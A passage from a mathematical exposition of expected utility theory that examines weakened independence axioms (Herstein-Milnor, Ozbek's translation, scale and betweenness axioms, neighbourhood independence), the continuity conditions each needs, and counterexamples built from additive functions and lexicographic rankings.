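Repeated halving never produces a weight of exactly 1/3, but the dyadic weights 5/16, 21/64 and 85/256 get progressively closer to it. In the same way, dyadic weights can come as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1.

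### From dyadic weights to all weights

The second step uses continuity to extend the result to the remaining weights. Let p and q be equally good, and write P(w) for wp + (1−w)r and Q(w) for wq + (1−w)r. Suppose the two mixtures are not equally good at some weight α, such as 1/3, and say P(α) is better than Q(α).

Some lottery on the segment between P(α) and Q(α) must then rank strictly between them. Consider the set of weights on P(α) at which the mixture of P(α) and Q(α) is at least as good as P(α), and the set at which it is at most as good as Q(α). Mixture continuity makes both sets closed. The first contains 1 and the second contains 0, and they cannot overlap because P(α) is better than Q(α). Two nonempty closed sets that don't overlap cannot fill the interval from 0 to 1, so some weight belongs to neither. Let m be the mixture at that weight. Since the person can compare any two lotteries,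 m must be worse than P(α) and better than Q(α).

With m fixed, the weights w at which P(w) is at most as good as m form a closed set that does not contain α, so P(w) is better than m at every weight close enough to α. For the same reason, Q(w) is worse than m at every weight close enough to α. Some dyadic weight w is close enough for both, and there P(w) is better than m and m is better than Q(w), so P(w) is better than Q(w). This contradicts the halving argument, which showed that P(w) and Q(w) are equally good at dyadic weights. Therefore P(α) and Q(α) are equally good.

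The argument needs m because mixture continuity compares a changing mixture with a fixed lottery. It does not apply directly to P(w) and Q(w), which both change with w.

### From indifference to a utility function

We now have independence for equally good lotteries at every weight. To find utilities by asking what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $40, we also need to know that a higher chance of $100 is strictly better. This follows easily from the full axiom, but the weaker one does not cover strict preferences, so we need continuity again.

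Suppose some chance of $100 short of certainty were at least as good as a sure $100. By mixture continuity, some chance would then be exactly as good, say 80%. Mixing both with "nothing", at weights 0.8 and 0.2, makes a 64% chance as good as an 80% chance. Repeating this gives 51.2% and then ever smaller chances, shrinking toward zero, that are all as good as a sure $100. The chances that are at least as good as a sure $100 form a closed set, so the set must contain zero, and "nothing" would be as good as $100.

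Any chance short of certainty is therefore worse than certainty, and a symmetric argument shows that any positive chance is better than none. The same reasoning applies to any pair of lotteries where one is better than the other. For example, a 50% chance of $100 is worse than a 70% chance, because it is a mixture of the 70% chance and getting nothing.

The rest is the substitution argument from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For each lottery p, there is exactly one probability U(p) such that p is as good as a gamble that gives the best prize with probability U(p) and the worst prize otherwise. Substituting these gambles for p and r in αp + (1−α)r gives the best prize with probability αU(p) + (1−α)U(r), so U is linear.

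Herstein and Milnor's original proof has similar main steps. In *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges*, O'Callaghan (2016) highlights three of their results: any lottery ranked between a better and a worse one is as good as some mixture of the two, every mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as both, and the mixing weight in the first result is unique.

If there are infinitely many prizes, there may be no best or worst lottery to build the gambles from. Denti, who starts from the full axiom, instead picks one lottery to have utility 0 and a better one to have utility 1. He then builds a linear utility on every range of the ranking that includes both, and shows that any two of these functions agree wherever they overlap, because the two chosen lotteries fix the scale. For example, suppose the lottery with utility 1 is as good as a mixture that gives weight α to some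 better lottery z and the rest to the lottery with utility 0. Then, by linearity, every function defined at z gives it a utility of 1/α.

### A ranking that obeys every rational weight

Without continuity, the halving argument still works but the second step fails. Two prizes are enough for an example, where a lottery is just a chance x of the better prize.

Let f be an additive function on the real numbers, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Then f(cx) = cf(x) for every rational number c. For instance, f(x) = 2f(x/2), because x = x/2 + x/2. Choose f so that f(1) = 1 and f(√2) = 0, and suppose a person prefers the chance with the higher value of f.

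This ranking is a weak order, and it satisfies the full independence condition at every rational weight α, for both strict preference and indifference. At such a weight, f(αx + (1−α)z) = αf(x) + (1−α)f(z), so mixing two chances with the same z multiplies the difference between their values by α and keeps its sign.

A chance of √2/2, about 71%, and no chance at all both have value 0, so the person is indifferent between them. Mixing each with "no chance", with weight √2/2 on the original, turns the first into a chance of √2/2 × √2/2 = 1/2, which has value 1/2. The second is still no chance, with value 0, so the person now strictly prefers the first mixture.

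Let m be a 25% chance of the prize, which has value 1/4. If we mix the 71% chance with no chance at a dyadic weight w, the result has value w × 0 = 0, which is below 1/4 however close w is to √2/2. But at √2/2 itself, the value is 1/2. The weights at which the mixture is at most as good as m therefore include every dyadic weight but not √2/2, so they do not form a closed set, and this is where the second step fails.

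A chance of 3 − 2√2, about 17%, has value 3, so the person also prefers it to a certainty of the prize. A chance of 2√2 − 2, about 83%, has value −2, so the person ranks it below no chance at all. *On nowhere continuous Costas functions and infinite Golomb rulers* (2008) includes a proof that the graph of any discontinuous additive function is dense in the plane. Every range of chances, however narrow, therefore contains some that this person ranks above a sure prize and some that they rank below no chance at all.

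For chances of the form a + b√2, with a and b rational, we can define the rule explicitly by assigning the value a. This covers every chance in the example. Extending the rule to all real numbers requires a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers from which every real number can be built in exactly one way as a finite sum with rational coefficients. *Characterizations of derivations* (2019) notes that any choice of values on the members of such a basis extends to exactly one additive function. We can therefore put 1 and √2 in the basis and assign them the values 1 and 0.

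The proof that a Hamel basis exists relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Some use of choice is needed to obtain our f. *On geometrical characterizations of $\mathbb R$-linear mappings* (2020) describes a model of set theory, due to Robert Solovay, in which a weaker choice principle holds that is sufficient for most everyday mathematics. In that model every additive function from the real numbers to the real numbers is linear, so f does not exist.

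Similarly, mild regularity conditions make an additive function linear. Continuity at a single point is enough, and so is measurability, a very weak condition that any function met in practice satisfies. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves both results. *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation* (2019) gives another sufficient condition, that the function is positive on small numbers. Someone who always prefers a higher chance of the better prize therefore cannot have preferences like these.

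A preference for better chances can replace continuity when there are two prizes, since the ranking is then just the order of the chances, but not when there are three, as an example from Ozbek shows. A person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and when two lotteries have equal expected utility, they look at the difference between the lotteries' chances of the middle prize. If the difference is rational, they are indifferent. If it is irrational, they prefer one of the lotteries, according to a carefully chosen division of the irrational numbers into two classes. Mixing at a rational weight preserves indifference, but mixing at an irrational weight turns a nonzero rational difference into an irrational one, so the person is no longer indifferent. This person always prefers better chances, because better chances raise expected utility, and yet they violate independence.

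### Ozbek's even-chance theorem

Ozbek's own even-chance theorem uses strong continuity, which requires that for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the weights α at which αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)s form a closed set. Both mixtures vary with α, but setting s = q fixes the second at q, so strong continuity includes mixture continuity as a special case.

With this condition, the second step does not need m. If p's mixture with r is at least as good as q's at every dyadic weight, then the set of weights at which this holds is closed and contains all the dyadic weights, so it contains every weight between 0 and 1.

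Ozbek uses an axiom about replacing the lottery mixed with both p and q. If ½p + ½r is at least as good as ½q + ½r, then ½p + ½s must be at least as good as ½q + ½s, for any s. Ozbek proves that this axiom is equivalent to expected utility for a weak order with strong continuity. The common consequence effect violates the same kind of axiom, but at weights other than ½.

The axiom doesn't compare p and q directly, but it constrains that comparison too. Suppose p is at least as good as q, and let h be their half-and-half mixture. Then q is half q and half q, while h is half p and half q, so they share a half of q. If q were better than h, replacing that shared half with p in both lotteries would imply that h is better than p. Then q would be better than p, which contradicts the assumption. So h is at least as good as q. Replacing the shared half with an arbitrary s then shows that ½p + ½s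 is at least as good as ½q + ½s.

When p and q are equally good, this argument works in both directions and gives even-chance independence. Herstein and Milnor's theorem then implies expected utility, with mixture continuity as the only continuity assumption. Strong continuity makes Ozbek's proof easier, but this version of the theorem does not need it.

Ozbek also states a version of the theorem with two other even-chance axioms. One says that the half-and-half mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. The other says that mixing each of two lotteries half and half with the worst prize preserves their ranking. Ozbek's proof extends the second axiom from weight 1/2 to every dyadic weight. This extension fails because mixing repeatedly with the worst prize gives only the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while reaching 3/4 requires mixing with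 other lotteries. This version of the theorem also fails.

A counterexample is a person who is indifferent between a 20% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $40, between 30% of $100 and 50% of $40, and between 40% of $100 and 80% of $40, with "nothing" as the outcome otherwise. Straight-line interpolation gives the pairs in between, and the pattern repeats at half the scale, a quarter of the scale and so on. Doubling the 30% pair makes a 60% chance of $100 as good as a sure $40. In the triangle, each indifference curve is the straight line through such a pair. To rank lotteries that are better than a sure $40, the person mixes each half and half with "nothing" and compares the results.

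The lines never cross, they shift continuously from worse lotteries to better ones, and halving the scale maps each line onto another. This person therefore satisfies both even-chance axioms and strong continuity. But independence fails when each lottery in the third pair gets weight 3/4 and "nothing" gets the rest. The 40% chance of $100 becomes 30%, and the 80% chance of $40 becomes 60%. The person finds a 30% chance of $100 only as good as a 50% chance of $40, so they prefer the second mixture. Ozbek's other theorem avoids this problem because its axiom covers mixtures with the worst prize at every weight.

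### What each theorem trades

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in its modern form, requires independence at every weight but only Archimedean continuity. Herstein and Milnor's requires much less independence and somewhat more continuity, which Ozbek describes as a trade-off. Herstein and Milnor assume independence only at a single weight and only for equally good lotteries, and each of these two restrictions requires a stronger assumption elsewhere.

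| Weak order with independence for | Archimedean continuity | Mixture continuity |
|---|---|---|
| equally good lotteries, weight 1/2 | not enough: the ranking by f | expected utility |
| equally good lotteries, every weight | not enough: only the possibility of $100 matters | expected utility |
| strictly ranked lotteries, every weight | expected utility | expected utility |

The ranking by f belongs in the first row because it satisfies Archimedean continuity. If p is better than q and q is better than r, a rational weight on p close enough to 1 gives a mixture of p and r whose value is close to f(p), and so above f(q). A rational weight on p close enough to 0 gives a mixture whose value is below f(q).

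The second row concerns the person who cares only whether $100 is possible. This person satisfies Archimedean continuity but is not an expected utility maximiser. If they find two lotteries equally good, either both might pay $100 or neither can, and mixing both with the same third lottery never changes that. So they satisfy independence for equally good lotteries at every weight. Archimedean continuity and independence for equally good lotteries therefore don't imply expected utility, even when independence holds at every weight. Ozbek suspects the same is true of his own continuity condition, which is also weaker than mixture continuity, but he does not prove it.

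The third row is a version due to Niels Jensen (1967), which requires a strict preference to survive mixing. David Kreps showed that Jensen's version, together with Archimedean continuity, implies the condition for equally good lotteries. If independence holds in full, the choice of continuity condition makes no difference. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) lists mixture continuity and an Archimedean condition among the conditions that can be used interchangeably in the expected utility theorem. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that strong continuity and mixture continuity are also equivalent under full independence, even for preferences that leave some lotteries unranked.

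Strong continuity is more useful when completeness is in doubt. The argument with m depends on every lottery being better than, worse than, or equally as good as P(α), which fails if the person cannot compare them. The argument from strong continuity avoids this assumption by comparing the two mixtures directly. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, who introduced strong continuity in 1998, used it to study incomplete preferences. They proved that if mixing never reverses a weak preference, strong continuity also guarantees the other direction of the axiom, so that a preference between two mixtures implies the same preference between the original lotteries.

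Herstein and Milnor also proved their theorem for any mixture set, not just for lotteries. A mixture set has a mixing operation that follows three rules: a mixture that gives p all the weight is p, the order of the components does not matter, and mixing αp + (1−α)r with more r reduces the weight on p proportionally. Lotteries follow these rules, but Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, points out that other objects do too. In one of his examples, a gamble pays $3 with chance 1/4 and otherwise leads to a second gamble, with a 1/3 chance of $1 and a 2/3 chance of $2. Swapping the $1 and $3 prizes leaves the overall chances at 1/4 for $1, 1/2 for $2 and 1/4 for $3. A mixture set can treat the original and swapped versions as different objects, so expected utility does not require people always to reduce a multi-stage gamble to its final chances.

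Mongin doubts that this gains much. In his construction, a simple one-stage lottery with three prizes is not defined. He recommends starting from a convex set of lotteries or adding axioms that have the same effect.

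## From restricted mixing partners to all lotteries

Herstein and Milnor restrict the mixing weight but allow any lottery as the mixing partner. One can instead allow every weight and restrict the partner. Ozbek breaks independence into three weaker axioms along these lines and shows which combinations imply the full axiom.

### Three weaker axioms in the triangle

Translation independence applies when the mixing partner changes. If αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r, then αp + (1−α)s is at least as good as αq + (1−α)s, for any s. In the probability triangle, replacing r with s slides the segment joining the two mixtures without turning it or changing its length, and the axiom requires the same end to remain the better one. Gambles 3 and 4 are Gambles 1 and 2 moved 0.89 to the right, so translation independence rules out the Allais choices and the common consequence effect in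 general.

Translation independence rules out the common ratio effect at rational weights, even though the effect involves shrinking a segment as well as moving it. Suppose p is better than q, and divide the segment from q to p into n equal pieces. The pieces are translations of one another, so either every step toward p is an improvement or none is. If none were, q would be at least as good as p, so every step is an improvement. Now mix p and q separately with "nothing", giving each a weight of m/n. The segment between the mixtures has the length and direction of m pieces laid end to end, so p's mixture is better. Kahneman and Tversky used a weight of 25%, so their typical subject violates translation independence. Reversals are possible at irrational weights, though no experiment could detect them. For example, the ranking by the additive function f satisfies translation independence but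 puts some chances of the prize below no chance.

Scale independence restricts the mixing partner to the worst prize, winning nothing. Mixing p and q with this prize must leave their ranking unchanged, whatever the weight. The mixing shrinks the segment between p and q toward the right-hand corner of the triangle, so the indifference curves are scaled copies of one another, centered on that corner.

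Scale independence rules out the common ratio effect but permits the common consequence effect. Suppose someone prefers whichever lottery lies farther from the right-hand corner, so their indifference curves are arcs of circles around it. Shrinking multiplies every distance from the corner by the same factor, so scale independence holds. With Allais's prizes, the squared distance is the square of the chance of winning something plus the square of the chance of $5 million. It is 1 for Gamble 1, 0.9901 for Gamble 2, 0.0121 for Gamble 3 and 0.02 for Gamble 4, so this person makes the usual Allais choices of Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. The ranking belongs to rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that transforms the chance of doing at least as well as each prize, in this case by squaring it. Burghart and colleagues point to power functions like this one as a known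 way to avoid the common ratio effect while allowing people to like or dislike mixtures.

Betweenness, which ranks a mixture of two lotteries between them or level with both, also amounts to independence with a restricted partner, one that ranks between the two lotteries or level with one of them. Suppose p is better than q, and r is such a partner. By betweenness, p's mixture with r is at least as good as r, and q's mixture with r is at most as good as r. At least one of these comparisons is strict, so p's mixture is better. Conversely, applying independence with p or q itself as the partner gives betweenness. Payró (2025) observes in *Mixture-betweenness* that mixing can then reverse a preference only if the partner is better than both lotteries or worse than both.

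Betweenness permits the common ratio effect because "nothing" is worse than both lotteries in those choices. It also permits the common consequence effect, since it makes indifference curves straight but not necessarily parallel. For example, suppose someone's indifference curves lie on lines through a point outside the triangle, 0.1 to the left of the origin and 2 below it, and they prefer lotteries on steeper lines. The slope is 2/0.1 = 20 for Gamble 1, 2.1/0.11 ≈ 19.1 for Gamble 2, 2/0.99 ≈ 2.02 for Gamble 3 and 2.1/1 = 2.1 for Gamble 4. This person therefore makes the usual Allais choices, Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

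A choice between p, a sure $1 million, and q, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, separates these two people. Gamble 1 is p, and Gamble 2 is a mixture of p and q. If q is at least as good as p, betweenness makes Gamble 2 at least as good as Gamble 1. If p is better than q, scale independence makes Gamble 3 better than Gamble 4. So anyone with the usual Allais preferences violates betweenness or scale independence. The person with circular curves prefers q and violates betweenness, while the person with the fan of lines prefers p and violates scale independence.

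### Which pairs of axioms are enough

Translation independence implies the full axiom when we add either of the other two, and neither proof uses continuity. Under scale independence, p is at least as good as q exactly when p's mixture with "nothing" is at least as good as q's. Translation independence then lets us replace "nothing" with any lottery r.

With betweenness, we first use q as the mixing partner. Suppose p is at least as good as q. By betweenness, αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as q, which equals αq + (1−α)q. Both mixtures contain q with weight 1−α, and translation independence lets us replace that shared portion with r. So αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r. If instead q is strictly better than p, the same steps with p and q swapped make q's mixture with r strictly better. The preference stays strict because if replacing the partner produced a tie, replacing it back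 would produce a tie in the original comparison. Together, the two cases prove both directions of the axiom.

For continuous rankings, scale independence and betweenness together also imply independence. Burghart and colleagues' proof uses the fact that straight indifference curves that are scaled copies of one another are parallel. This argument doesn't work for every ranking, because a person may have no indifference curves, as in an example Ozbek gives.

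The person in the example compares lotteries first by the chance that the prize is $100 if they win anything, and breaks ties by the chance of winning anything. Getting nothing for certain scores zero on both. Let p be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and q be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), where the entries are again the chances of nothing, $40 and $100. In both lotteries, half the chance of winning is for $100, so the person prefers p, which wins with chance 0.8, to q, which wins with chance 0.4.

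If we mix each lottery half and half with "nothing", $100 still makes up half of the winning chance in both mixtures, and p's mixture still has the better chance of winning. If we instead mix each half and half with $100, we get (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) from p and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) from q. Now $100 makes up 7/9 of the winning chance in p's mixture, about 78%, and 6/7 in q's, about 86%. The person prefers q's mixture, which violates independence.

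Scale independence holds because mixing with "nothing" reduces the chances of $40 and $100 by the same factor. Betweenness holds because both scores of a mixture lie between those of its components. The exception is a mixture with "nothing", which keeps the first score and lowers the second. The two scores together determine the lottery, so no two different lotteries are equally good. This person prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $100 to a sure $40.

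### One indifference line

Ozbek's weak continuity axiom excludes this person. It requires that, for any two prizes other than the worst, there are two equally good lotteries over only these prizes and the worst one, where the first lottery gives a larger chance of one prize and the second gives a larger chance of the other. With three prizes, one such pair is enough. Ozbek proves that a weak order satisfies scale independence, betweenness and weak continuity if and only if it has an expected utility representation. He assumes throughout that the best prize is strictly better than every other lottery and the worst is strictly worse.

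The proof constructs one indifference line and uses it to rank all the other lotteries. Suppose a person is indifferent between the lotteries (0.58, 0.3, 0.12) and (0.66, 0.1, 0.24).

1. Betweenness makes every lottery on the segment between these two equally good. It also extends the line beyond them. If a lottery further along were better than the far end of the segment, the near end, which is a mixture of the two, would be better than the far end as well. The same argument excludes a worse lottery. The line runs to the edges of the triangle, where it meets a 50% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of $100.
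2. By scale independence, we can double both chances, so a sure $40 is as good as a 60% chance of $100. Betweenness again fills in the line between them. Giving $40 a utility of 0.6, this line contains exactly the lotteries with expected utility 0.6.
3. We can project every other lottery onto this line from the "nothing" corner. For example, (0, 0.5, 0.5) has expected utility 0.8, and giving it weight 3/4 and "nothing" weight 1/4 puts it on the line. A 50% chance of $100 is a mixture of the 60% chance, with weight 5/6, and "nothing".
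4. Two lotteries with the same expected utility need the same rescaling to reach the line, so scale independence makes them equally good. If one has a higher expected utility, mixing it with "nothing" brings it level with the other. Betweenness makes that mixture worse than the original, so the original is the better of the two.

The partner must be the worst prize, or with a corresponding change the best one, because the proof requires projecting every lottery from the partner onto the line. Projecting from the sure $40 would not work, since it lies on the line.

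Ozbek leaves open whether Archimedean continuity implies weak continuity in general, but it does when betweenness holds. Under betweenness, a gamble for $100 gets better as the chance of winning rises, so the threshold argument from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a chance at which the gamble is exactly as good as a sure $40. Ozbek's theorem therefore holds with either kind of continuity.

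*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch 2024) proves a similar result for someone whose preferences satisfy full independence. With three prizes, indifference between any two different lotteries implies expected utility. With four prizes, this requires indifference among three lotteries that do not lie on one line. These conditions are enough because independence extends the indifference to parallel lines everywhere.

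Betweenness alone cannot do this, as an adaptation of one of Bauch's examples shows. Suppose someone treats all lotteries with a 50% chance of $100 as equally good. They rank every other pair of lotteries by the chance of $100, and break ties in favour of the smaller chance of nothing. Their preferences satisfy betweenness and include a whole line of equally good lotteries, but are lexicographic everywhere else.

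### Why Ozbek's axioms cannot be weaker

Scale independence covers both strict preferences and ties, and the theorem needs both. To show this, Ozbek uses betweenness preferences that are not expected utility, and incorrectly argues that they preserve strict preferences under mixing with the worst prize. The person with the fan of lines prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but after mixing prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which reverses the strict preference.

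A different ranking does prove the point. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, with the same utilities of 0 for "nothing", 0.6 for $40 and 1 for $100. When two lotteries have equal expected utility, they are indifferent if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise prefer the lottery with the larger chance of $40. This ranking satisfies betweenness and weak continuity, and mixing with "nothing" always preserves strict preferences. But they are indifferent between a sure $40 and a 60% chance of $100, and prefer a 50% chance of $40 to a 30% chance of $100, so mixing with "nothing" does not always preserve indifference.

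We also cannot weaken betweenness to let a mixture of a better and a worse lottery tie with one of them. Adapting another of Ozbek's examples, suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility and breaks ties in favour of lotteries in which $100 is at least as likely as $40. Scale independence holds because mixing with "nothing" never changes which of the two prizes is likelier. Weak continuity holds because many lotteries with the same expected utility are on the same side of the tie-break. Suppose a 60% chance of $100 and a sure $40 have the same expected utility, so this person prefers the 60% chance of $100. The half-and-half mixture of the two gives $40 with chance 0.5 and $100 with chance 0.3, so it loses the tie-break and is only as good as the sure $40.

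Translation independence cannot replace the other two axioms either. Ozbek's ranking breaks ties according to whether differences in probability are rational. It satisfies translation independence and weak continuity, but not expected utility. With mixture continuity, translation independence would be enough by itself, since even its half-and-half version is enough.

### Strict preferences and ties

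The distinction between strict preferences and ties also matters for independence with unrestricted partners. According to Gustafsson, if the person can compare any two lotteries, mixing can violate the axiom in three ways. It may reverse a strict preference, turn one into a tie, or turn a tie into a strict preference. Different versions of the axiom forbid different violations.

| If p is … | then after mixing, p's mixture must be … | Reversed preference | Preference becomes tie | Tie becomes preference |
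|---|---|---|---|---|
| better than q | at least as good as q's | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| at least as good as q | at least as good as q's | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| better than q | better than q's | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| as good as q | as good as q's | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

The third row is Jensen's strict version. Without continuity, someone can satisfy it even though mixing breaks some of their ties. Suppose they prefer a smaller chance of nothing and, when those chances are equal, a larger chance of $100, except that they are indifferent between $40 and $100 when they are certain to get one of them. Mixing preserves their strict preferences, because a strict preference between two lotteries with the same chance of nothing arises only when that chance is above zero, and mixing keeps it above zero. But they are indifferent between a sure $40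 and a sure $100, while they prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a 50% chance of $40.

Archimedean continuity rules this out. Suppose, for contradiction, that p and q are equally good, but mixing each with r at weight α makes p's mixture, P, better than q's mixture, Q. Take some lottery s that is better than p and q, and let S be its mixture with r at the same weight. The proof has three steps.

1. By the strict version, βs + (1−β)q is better than q for every β between 0 and 1, and so better than p.
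2. Mixing this lottery and p with r, again at weight α, gives βS + (1−β)Q and P. By the strict version, βS + (1−β)Q is better than P for every β, however small.
3. But S is better than P and P is better than Q, so Archimedean continuity requires some mixture of S and Q to be worse than P.

If no lottery is better than p and q, we can use the mirror-image argument with a worse lottery. If there is no worse one either, the person is indifferent between all lotteries, and P could not have been better than Q.

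Ozbek leaves open whether Jensen's version implies expected utility when weak continuity replaces Archimedean continuity. It does when there are three prizes and the person ranks them strictly. Weak continuity gives two equally good lotteries, p and q. Suppose both were better than their half-and-half mixture, h. Since p is better than h, mixing each equally with h shows that ½p + ½h is better than h. Since q is better than h, mixing each equally with p shows that h is better than ½p + ½h, a contradiction. Similar arguments cover other weights and the case where h is better, so every lottery on the segment from p to q is equally good.

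If one of two lotteries on any parallel line were better than the other, we could mix both with a suitable partner, giving the pair a small enough weight to place a smaller copy of it on the segment from p to q. The strict version would then make one end of the copy better than the other, which is impossible because all lotteries on that segment are equally good. So all lotteries on any one line with this slope are equally good. Each such line meets the edge of the triangle where $40 has no chance, and the strict version ranks the gambles on that edge by their chance of $100. The person therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

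### Betweenness preferences

In the 1980s the economists Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel developed theories that keep betweenness and give up the rest of independence. In Chew's weighted utility, all the indifference lines in the triangle radiate from a single point, as in the fan-of-lines example above (Chew and Epstein 1989). Expected utility is the limiting case where the point is infinitely far away and the lines become parallel.

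Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, allows any arrangement of straight indifference lines that do not cross inside the triangle. He assumes a weak order with a best and a worst lottery, betweenness, solvability, and a mild condition that better prizes improve certain simple gambles. Solvability requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

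Under these axioms, each value v between 0 and 1 has its own utility function, which assigns 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best. A lottery's value is the one v that equals its expected utility under the function for v. To find the middle prize's utility at v, Dekel takes the indifference line through the gamble that pays the best prize with probability v and the worst prize otherwise. He then draws a parallel line through the point where the middle prize is certain. This line meets the edge between the worst and best prizes at a gamble whose probability of the best prize equals the middle prize's utility.

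In the fan-of-lines example, the utility of $1 million at level v is (v + 2)/3.1. Gamble 2 pays $1 million with chance 0.89 and $5 million with chance 0.10, so its value solves 0.89(v + 2)/3.1 + 0.10 = v, which gives about 0.946. The values of Gambles 1, 3 and 4 are about 0.952, 0.074 and 0.100. The utility of $1 million is about 0.95 at the level of Gambles 1 and 2, where the person would need a very high chance of $5 million to give it up, and about 0.67 at the level of Gambles 3 and 4. Along each indifference line the person evaluates lotteries like an expected utility maximiser, but the utilities change from one line to the next.

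Payró derives this kind of representation from a weak order, continuity and betweenness on any compact convex set (roughly, a closed and bounded set that contains all mixtures of its members), so it doesn't depend on the geometry of lotteries. He applies it to choices where probabilities are unknown.

These preferences confirm Samuelson's objection to Friedman and Savage, because no mixture ranks above or below both of its components, yet independence fails. Dekel argues that betweenness is worth keeping because it avoids two problems. If people strictly disliked mixtures, a game might have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), because some games have one only if players randomise. People who strictly liked mixtures could be dynamically inconsistent, planning one choice and then making another.

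But Gustafsson's two-premise argument can still apply to people who satisfy betweenness, because the person with the fan of lines reverses a strict preference when both options are mixed with "nothing".

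## From small neighbourhoods to the whole set of lotteries

We can also restrict independence to lotteries that lie close together. Neighbourhood independence requires every lottery to have a neighbourhood, an open convex set of lotteries around it, in which the axiom holds for any mixing weight and any partner from that set. "Open" means that if the set contains a lottery, it also contains every lottery close enough to that one. The neighbourhoods may be tiny, and their size may vary from one lottery to the next.

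Ke and Zhao point out that, for a weak order on a convex set of lotteries, this condition implies independence everywhere. Two lemmas in their appendix contain the main tools for a proof, but they assume continuity throughout. The proof below does not use continuity, and it uses completeness and transitivity only in its last step.

### Inside one neighbourhood

Within a neighbourhood, the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the direction from one to the other. Take four lotteries over nothing, $40 and $100 that share a neighbourhood:

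- p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and q = (0.21, 0.48, 0.31)
- r = (0.25, 0.42, 0.33) and s = (0.26, 0.40, 0.34)

Moving from q to p lowers the chances of nothing and of $100 by 0.01 each and raises the chance of $40 by 0.02. Moving from s to r makes the same changes, so p − q = r − s. Mixing p and q half and half with s turns p into (0.23, 0.45, 0.32) and q into (0.235, 0.44, 0.325). Mixing r and s half and half with q turns r into the first of these lotteries and s into the second. By independence, neither mixture changes the ranking, so p is at least as good as q exactly when r is at least as good as s.

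The moves can differ in length. If p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive number λ, we mix p and q with s, giving s the weight λ/(1+λ), and mix r and s with q, giving q the weight 1/(1+λ). The two pairs of mixtures are again the same, because p + λs = q + λr.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) proves a global result of this kind for preferences that may leave some lotteries unranked. Under full independence, transitivity and a strong continuity condition, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the difference between them belongs to a fixed set of preferred directions. Inside a neighbourhood, the argument above needs only the axiom, but it uses s and q as mixing partners. It therefore fails under weak local independence, where the only partner is the lottery at the centre of the neighbourhood.

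### Moving a comparison to another place

Let p and q be any two lotteries, such as a sure $40 and a fair coin flip for $100. They may not share a neighbourhood, but we can reproduce the comparison on a small scale near any lottery w by comparing (1−ε)w + εp with (1−ε)w + εq for small ε. With w = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.02, the mixtures are (0.196, 0.51, 0.294) and (0.206, 0.49, 0.304), which differ by as much as p and q did in the previous example. Adding a small multiple of p − q to w would not always work, because the result could have a negative probability if w gives some prize no chance.

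Both copies lie in w's neighbourhood for small enough ε. The choice of ε doesn't matter, because the direction from the copy of q to the copy of p is the same for every such ε. We call the move from q to p acceptable at w if the copy of p is at least as good as the copy of q.

Suppose the move is acceptable at w, and let v be another lottery in w's neighbourhood. We can choose ε small enough that the copies made at v lie in both v's neighbourhood and w's. Whether the move is acceptable at v depends on how the person ranks these copies. Inside w's neighbourhood, they point in the same direction as the copies made at w, so the person must rank them the same way. The move is therefore acceptable at v too. By the same reasoning, if the move is unacceptable at w, it is unacceptable throughout w's neighbourhood.

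The move from q to p is therefore acceptable at every lottery or at none. On the straight line between any two lotteries, each point has a stretch around it on which the move's acceptability does not change, so the points where the move is acceptable and the points where it is not form two open sets. Two non-overlapping open sets cannot fill an interval unless one of them is empty, so the move is either acceptable at both lotteries or unacceptable at both.

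### Joining short steps

To link the small copies to the comparison between p and q, we divide the segment from q to p into n equal steps, with n large enough that the two ends of each step share a neighbourhood. Such an n exists, because otherwise the segment would contain pairs of points, closer and closer together, that shared no neighbourhood. These pairs would accumulate at some lottery z on the segment, and z's neighbourhood would eventually contain both members of a pair, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call a distance below which any two points share a neighbourhood a Lebesgue number.

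Every step points in the direction from q to p. If the move from q to p is acceptable everywhere, then the end of each step is at least as good as its start, and by transitivity p is at least as good as q. If the move is acceptable nowhere, then by completeness the end of each step is worse than its start, and by transitivity p is worse than q. So p is at least as good as q exactly when the move from q to p is acceptable everywhere.

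The full axiom follows because the mixtures αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r differ by α(p − q), which has the same direction as p − q. The person must therefore rank the mixtures in the same order as p and q.

Extending a result from small regions to a whole set is not always this easy. In *From local to global additive representation*, Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) studied preferences over alternatives with several components, where a person adds up the values of the components. Such a representation may exist around every alternative without existing for the whole set, even if the set is convex. Their proof also joins overlapping regions one by one, but it needs extra conditions, such as that the alternatives at each level of preference form a connected set. In their setting the value functions can be curved, so the same move may be an improvement in one place and a loss in another. Neighbourhood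 independence rules out such reversals for lotteries, and in a convex set a straight segment joins any two lotteries.

### What the proof does not use

The last step uses the compactness of the segment between two lotteries, and the argument does not assume that preferences are continuous. The theorem therefore covers the person who prefers a smaller chance of winning nothing and uses the chance of $100 only to break ties, although no utility function represents this person's ranking. Continuity matters only once independence holds everywhere. Archimedean continuity then gives expected utility by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

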